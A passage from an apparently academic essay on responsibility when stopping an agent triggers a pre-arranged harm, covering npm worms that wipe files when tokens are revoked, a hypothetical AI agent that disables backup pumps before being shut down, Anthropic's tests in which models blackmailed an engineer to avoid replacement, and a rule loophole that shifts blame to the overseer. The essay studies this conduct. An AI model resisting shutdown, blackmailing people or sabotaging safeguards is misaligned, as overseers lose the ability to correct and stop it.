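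Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports that a worm found in November 2025 infected 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The worm stole tokens, sent them out through the code-hosting site GitHub and used them to infect more packages. GitLab (2025), which runs a similar site, reported that the worm would try to destroy the user's files if an infected computer lost access to both GitHub and npm. GitLab warned that if npm cancelled the stolen tokens in bulk, the worm might wipe files on thousands of computers at once. Datadog described the deletion as a last resort for a copy of the worm that could neither spread nor send out data, so it is less clear that a later takedown would set it off.

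The link was more direct in the May version. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), this version left a program running in the background that checked the stolen token every minute. If the owner had cancelled the token, the program tried to delete the victim's home directory, which holds the user's own files.

A worm found in August checked in the same way, but it responded by running a command that the attacker supplied and could change remotely. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, wrote that the command might destroy data, reinfect the machine or do "nothing at all". So a responder could discover the trigger without being able to learn what it would do. These four analyses describe what the worms were built to do, but none reports how many people lost files.

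Marinho, a security researcher, said that cancelling stolen tokens immediately had been right in almost every such incident he had worked on. For the August worm, however, he recommended disconnecting the infected computer from the network but leaving it switched on, copying the evidence, removing the malicious program, and only then cancelling the tokens. Disconnecting the computer is safe because the program acts only when it gets a reply from GitHub that the token has stopped working, and it can't get that reply offline. Disconnecting also stops the worm from sending out more data.

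Disarming first takes time, and the delay often harms other people. While the responder cleans up, other programmers may be installing infected packages. The August worm spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours. Disconnecting a computer also does not make a stolen token harmless, because a thief who has already copied it can use it from another computer.

A responder who cancelled a token before anyone had described this kind of trap did nothing wrong, even if a colleague's files disappeared as a result. The responder followed the standard advice and had no reason to doubt it. After GitLab's warning in November 2025, a professional had reason to check for a trap first, and had more reason after the May worm. But someone who has read a general warning may still not know about a particular worm. Marinho published his advice about 32 hours after the first infected release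 in August, and it would be harsh to blame a small company's only engineer for cancelling tokens before then.

What someone should know also depends on their role. We can't reasonably expect a hobbyist who maintains one small package to read security bulletins every morning. But the company that runs npm can cancel thousands of tokens at once, so it should first find out what that would set off.

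Some victims may also have made the attack easier. In May the attackers got in because a software project called TanStack had misconfigured its automated handling of outside contributions. That is a far smaller fault than ignoring a specific warning about an attack on a school. Such a mistake does not make it wrong to cancel a token later, but people whose mistake let the worm in have a stronger reason to take on the burden of removing it carefully.

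If responders always wait when they suspect a trap, an attacker can gain time by pretending to have set one. A responder who suspects a trap should therefore disconnect the machine and quickly check for one, rather than leave the worm online while people debate what to do.

### Stop now or disarm first?

A simple calculation shows when the delay is worth it. A running agent does 2 units of harm an hour. If it has arranged a harm, stopping it at once sets off another 10 units. Disarming the arrangement first takes three hours, during which the agent does 6 units of harm. The stopper puts the chance that the arrangement exists at *p*.

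Stopping at once results in 10*p* units of harm on average. Disarming first results in 6 units whether or not there is anything to disarm, so it is better only if *p* exceeds 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, stopping at once is the better choice because it results in 5 units on average, although it will set off the full 10 half the time.

The threshold is the harm the agent does while it is being disarmed, divided by the harm that an immediate stop would set off. Restraining the agent in the meantime lowers the threshold. If disconnecting a machine cuts its harm to half a unit an hour, the machine does only 1.5 units of harm during disarming, and disarming is worth doing whenever *p* exceeds 0.15.

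A stopper may also be able to check whether an arrangement exists. Suppose a reliable check takes half an hour, and this delay counts as a loss of 1 unit. If the check finds nothing, the stopper stops the agent immediately. If it finds an arrangement, the stopper disarms it, which adds a loss of 6 units. The average loss from checking first is therefore 1 + 6*p*, where *p* is the probability that an arrangement exists.

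| Chance that the arrangement exists | Stop at once | Disarm first | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 |

With these numbers, checking is the best choice if *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.83. A stopper who thinks the chance is even and doesn't check is careless, although stopping at once would be better than spending three hours disarming. O'Connor's questions to the co-pilot would have been a quick check of this kind.

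The calculation assumes that disarming always works. If it works only three times in four, and the stop still sets off the harm after a failed attempt, disarming is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 0.8. If it works less than 60 per cent of the time, disarming is never worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the agent does harm at a steady rate and doesn't notice what the stopper is doing. An agent that notices might set off the harm early or build a second trap.

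The hardest number to find is *p*. A stopper usually has to guess it from warnings, past cases and whatever the agent has said, and the agent may be lying. The European court's rule about honest beliefs held for good reasons is a sensible way to judge the guess. Under that rule, a stopper who reasonably puts the chance at 0.1 and then sets off the harm has been unlucky, while one who ignores good evidence that the chance is 0.9 and stops the agent has been reckless, even if nothing happens.

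The calculation also leaves out who gets hurt. It treats 6 units spread thinly over thousands of users as less bad than 10 units that fall on one person, and would do so even if the units were deaths. Anyone who thinks setting off a harm needs a stronger justification than letting an agent continue will want to disarm at a lower value of *p* than 0.6. A stopper known to wait for three hours may also encourage other agents to arrange harms, which is a reason to wait less often.

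### What a justified stopper may still owe

A stopper can meet all these conditions and still set off a terrible harm. In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident may regret it, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams called *agent-regret*, because he was the one who did it. Other people will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted the comfort too readily.

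Agent-regret differs from guilt because the driver can feel it without believing that he did anything wrong. It can also follow a deliberate act, such as the officer's arrest of Rudd. She may be right to arrest him, but we would expect the two deaths to trouble her more than they trouble someone who reads about them. Telling her that she should feel nothing because Rudd is to blame would be a mistake. It would be worse to treat her distress as evidence that she is also to blame, which an arranger would like her to believe.

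Williams thought the driver might want to do something for the family as recompense. The law sometimes requires this of people who acted rightly, as in the real case of the shipowner who had to pay for the damaged dock. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm kept vessels from leaving the harbour for two days. As Petersen notes in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, nobody disputed that keeping the ship tied up was reasonable. But in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota made the shipowner pay $500, reasoning that the owner had saved its own property at the expense of someone else's.

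This reason applies to only some stoppers. A company that cancels a token to protect its own network, knowing that a customer may lose files, is a lot like the shipowner and should pay the customer. The officer who arrests Rudd gains nothing for herself. The people at the station and the public she works for benefit, so the public should pay.

American courts don't always follow *Vincent*. The Sixth Circuit said that if O'Connor had acted reasonably, he would have been privileged to shoot at the plane, so the owner's claim would have failed. A justified rescue would then leave the owner with the loss. *Vincent* seems fairer, since the owner had no more to do with the hijacking than any other taxpayer did.

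After Beslan, Russia compensated all the applicants as victims of a terrorist attack. It based the amounts on how badly each person had suffered, without waiting for the criminal investigation to establish who was at fault. The European Court of Human Rights approved of this approach, but awarded each applicant a further €3,000 to €50,000 for the state's own violations. A government that pays in this way can still try to recover the money from the arranger if he is alive and able to pay.

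The court thought victims also needed access to the truth. Much of what the Beslan families knew about the use of force came from parliamentary commissions, because the official investigation had maintained that the state's weapons had not injured or killed any hostages. Like Eaton's technical staff, the officer who arrests Rudd owes people an honest account. She could tell the prisoners' families when she learned about the bomb, what else she considered, and why she went ahead.

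## Who bears the blame when the agent is an AI system?

In the cases so far, a person or group arranged the harm, so somebody could usually be held responsible for it, whatever the stopper had done. A judge could send Davis Lu to prison and consider making him repay Eaton. An AI system could arrange a similar harm, but nobody can imprison it, it owns nothing, and it may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

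Suppose a water company uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, to run the pumps that keep a low-lying street dry. If the agent goes offline, a simple backup controller is supposed to take over. One night, without being asked, the agent changes the backup's settings so that it won't start. A week later, the overseer on duty sees the agent moving company money without permission and shuts it down. The pumps stop and forty homes flood.

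The agent is the arranger, at least in the sense that it set up the harm. To be blameworthy, it would also have to understand that flooding people's homes is wrong and be able to act on that understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could do this. Liability is simpler, because a court can't collect damages from something that owns no property. The company could delete the agent, but that would be more like recalling a faulty product than punishing someone.

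The developer, which built and trained the agent, is at fault if it knew or should have known that its systems sometimes interfere with being shut down, and it had a practical way to reduce that tendency or warn its customers.

The water company decided what the agent could change, even though it didn't train the agent. Its staff didn't need to understand machine learning to see that a system running the pumps should not also be able to edit the backup. The company could also have tested the backup every few days.

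The overseer controlled only the off switch. She had no reason to suspect that the backup was disabled, so she is no more to blame than Eaton was for disabling Lu's account.

### Can it be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that sometimes no human is responsible for what a machine does. We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can predict and control its behaviour. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour through experience, so even a careful maker can't predict everything it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

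Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs. The officer who sent it did not choose the target either. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded armies should not use these weapons.

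People can be to blame for a harm without being able to predict its details, which answers the common objection that this argument demands too much foresight. Someone who lets a half-trained guard dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he couldn't predict which one. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related point in 2016 by comparing military robots to bridges. If a bridge collapses under less than the load it was required to withstand, the engineers are at fault. If the required load was too low, whoever set it is at fault. If everyone did their job and the bridge fell in a freak storm, it isn't puzzling that nobody is to blame.

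In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that holding someone responsible involves more than finding a person to punish. We can also demand explanations and changes, including from a developer that didn't predict how its system would behave.

These replies make the gap much smaller but don't quite close it. A developer and a water company might both take every sensible precaution and still face a harm that nobody could have anticipated. The householders would still need money, and the law could make one of the companies pay without proof of fault, as it does with some defective products. But there might be nobody who deserves to be punished. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and worried that people's wish to punish someone would lead them to pick a scapegoat.

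The overseer would be an obvious choice. But blame that the agent can't bear doesn't pass to the person who turned it off.

### The person nearest the switch

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how such scapegoating happens. The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

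One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly in control, misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but pilots who rely on automation get little practice at flying by hand, and the autopilot disconnected at a moment when flying by hand was unusually difficult.

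Operators can also be at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety practices, and its software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. We can't infer from Vasquez's guilt whether Uber was treated too leniently.

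An overseer who shuts down an AI system is even more exposed to blame than a pilot, because her own action sets off the harm. The water company's records will show that she pressed the switch at 2.14 a.m. and the pumps stopped at once. The agent's change to the backup may be one line among thousands from the week before. An investigator who works backwards from the flood will reach her first, and a company that would rather not discuss the permissions it gave the agent has little reason to keep looking.

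### Borrowing from the law of employees and agents

Lawyers have mostly looked for ways to hold people or companies responsible for what AI systems do. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts with agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. It requires both sides to agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. It isn't clear that software can agree to anything, so the law applies to it only by analogy.

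Kolt thinks agency law identifies the problems well. An agent may know things that the person it works for doesn't, have wide discretion, or be disloyal. But the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability and "visibility", among other principles. Visibility would have helped the overseer most. If the agent's changes to safety equipment had raised an alarm, somebody could have repaired the backup long before she needed it.

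Several of the doctrines discussed earlier depend on the agent's state of mind. For example, provocative act murder requires malice, and whether an army is using human shields depends on its intent. If an AI system has no intentions in the legal sense, those rules can't apply to it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this problem in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024). They would judge the people who build and use such systems by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

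Mihailis Diamantis proposed in "Employed Algorithms" (2023) that a corporation should answer for an algorithm much as it does for an employee, if it substantially controls the algorithm and benefits from its work. The water company would then probably have to pay for the flood even if nobody could establish why the agent disabled the backup. This is a sensible rule about who pays, though it doesn't show that anyone at the company behaved badly.

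### Blackmail in a fictional company

A developer's blame depends heavily on whether it could have foreseen that its system would try to make shutdown harmful. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic tested whether its own models would do this.

*Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) describes the first test, in which researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Its only real options were to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail, and in most runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

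Anthropic followed this with a study called "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, an executive named Kyle planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. These figures show how models of that time behaved in a situation designed to tempt them, not how often a model in an ordinary office would blackmail anybody.

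The following May, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the behaviour came largely from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and not from later training that had accidentally rewarded it. Later safety training should have corrected the behaviour, but nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Given an email account and a crisis, the model seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

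Training the model on examples in which it had resisted similar temptations reduced misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the model's reasons for resisting reduced it to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

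Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward never blackmail anyone in this test. This is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and his colleagues also warned that a perfect score on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere, and that other developers might not get the same results with these methods.

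For this harm, the findings considerably weaken Matthias's argument, which excused makers who could neither foresee nor control what their machines did. Since 2025 every serious developer has had reason to know that a model may threaten people to avoid being shut down, and since 2026 there has been published evidence that training can reduce the tendency. A developer that released an agent today without testing for it could hardly claim that such threats were unforeseeable.

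### A threat needs someone left to carry it out

The blackmail in these tests depended on a later choice by the model. Kutasov and his colleagues published a sample of the model's reasoning, which describes threatening to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels my decommissioning". If Kyle refused, the model would still have to send the damaging email before he shut it down.

This timing makes AI systems different from human hostage-takers. Rudd could press his button after the officer arrested him, but an AI system can't act once it is off. To carry out its threat after a shutdown, it needs an automatic mechanism, such as an email scheduled in advance or a disabled backup, or another copy of itself running elsewhere. An overseer who faces a real pre-arranged harm is therefore probably in the position of the officer in the sensor version, whose own act completes the harm.

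Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, explains why a system might make such threats. He considers an agent that can either leave its shutdown button alone or do something that it expects will make the button less likely to be pressed. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. He lists threats among the ways an agent could resist shutdown, along with disabling the switch and copying itself to new servers.

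A trap lowers the probability of a shutdown only if the overseer knows about it. Lu's hidden program did nothing to protect his job and makes sense only as revenge. An agent that aims only to keep running would have a reason to announce its trap, though perhaps not until it is too late to disarm it. Overseers might therefore get some warning, which helps them but also exposes them to more blame.

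No deployed AI system is publicly known to have arranged a harm to follow its own shutdown. People wrote the worms that deleted files when someone cancelled a stolen token. But AI agents have caused harm outside the companies testing them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, during an internal test of hacking skills. The published accounts of that attack describe no trap for anyone who stopped the agent.

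### "The overseer did it"

A badly written safety rule could encourage an AI system to build such a trap. Suppose a rule forbids the water company's agent from ever doing harm, but counts damage as the agent's harm only if no human acts between the agent's action and the damage. The engineers might reasonably write it that way so that the agent doesn't refuse to give a driver directions because he might speed.

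Under this rule, disabling the backup counts as harmless because the street stays dry until a human overseer turns the agent off, and the flood is then attributed to the overseer. The agent could remove every safe way of shutting it down without breaking the rule. The problem is worse if a second rule requires the agent to prevent humans from doing harm. Shutting the agent down would then count as a human doing harm, so the second rule would require the agent to resist.

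Most accounts of responsibility reject this excuse. Disabling the backup was a but-for cause of the flood. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, the overseer's act does not break the causal link, because she knew nothing about the backup. Her act would not break the link even if she had known, because she would have been trying to stop a theft, not using the trap to flood a street. In *Pizano*, the court held a robber answerable for using a human shield even though the man who fired had not seen the shield. The laws of war forbid placing civilians around a target whether or not anyone attacks. Consequentialists also reject the excuse, because they think it makes no difference who acted last.

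Two of the formulas discussed earlier give the excuse some support, but neither is a good reason to accept it. Glanville Williams's "final wielder of human autonomy", read literally, is always the overseer, since the agent isn't human. But Williams made an exception for people acting under pressure that the first person created. Gewirth's principle of the intervening action would clear the agent if the overseer knew about the backup and recklessly went ahead, but that principle had already failed in cases where everyone was human.

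These accounts are useful even if the agent can't be blamed, because they also describe what a sensible rule for it should count. The engineers could tell it to count harms that come about through other people's reactions, weighted by the likelihood of those harms. Suppose the flood would do 100 units of harm and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will shut the agent down. Disabling the backup then adds 30 units of expected harm, so the rule forbids it.

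But suppose the agent also tells everyone what it has done, and the chance of a shutdown falls to 1 per cent. The expected harm is then only 1 unit, so the better a threat works, the less harm the agent is charged with under this rule. The engineers should therefore have the agent estimate how much worse its arrangement would make a shutdown if one happened, which is 100 units whatever the chance of a shutdown.

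Even this version needs a limit. If the agent runs the pumps well for ten years, the company may let its old equipment rust and its engineers retire, and a shutdown will become more harmful even though the agent has arranged nothing. A rule that counted all of this against the agent would forbid it from being useful. The agent should not remove a safeguard unless its task requires it, and the company is responsible for not becoming so dependent on the agent.

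### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which would let the government order an AI system's shutdown. The bill would apply to systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. It would cover companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

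Under the bill text Lieu posted, dated 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users and shut the systems down. The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, and a system hiding its actions from monitoring. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Disabling the backup pumps would probably qualify as such a scenario, if the system was large enough for the bill to apply.

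A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could later go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not specify who is liable for harm that an ordered shutdown causes. It would fine companies for breaking the rules, but the fines would not compensate the householders. It also does not protect a company that obeys an order from lawsuits by customers harmed as a result. Other provisions might prevent some harm. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move operations to a backup. A company under an order would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them.

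Another weakness of the emergency power is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the department to weigh the harm the shutdown would do or to check for a trap first. A severe incident could therefore seem to justify an immediate shutdown even where waiting an hour would save lives. A careful official would make these checks anyway, but it would be better for the law to require them.

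The flooded householders would have to rely on ordinary law. They could sue the water company or the developer, but either might answer that it was only obeying an order. Suing the government would be difficult. The pilot's widow did win her case over the Jacksonville hijacking, but federal law bars many claims about officials' policy judgements, and the government would probably argue that a shutdown order is such a judgement. A public fund for the householders would be fairer, for the same reason that the public should pay for the harm Rudd's arrest sets off.

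Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office on 3 January. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who also supports requiring a kill switch, had said in October that he hoped for AI legislation in that period, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

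It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach a few days earlier. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption makes sense for Anthropic's fictional company, where there was no real Kyle to blackmail, but much less sense once a test has harmed somebody outside it.

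California is considering a similar power. A state report proposes binding shutdown orders that would stay in force during appeals, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The developer would have the first duty to contain a dangerous system, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases, when the company couldn't or wouldn't act. Independent experts would regularly test whether systems could resist being shut down. They should also check what a shutdown would set off, since a system can switch off on command and still leave a backup disabled.
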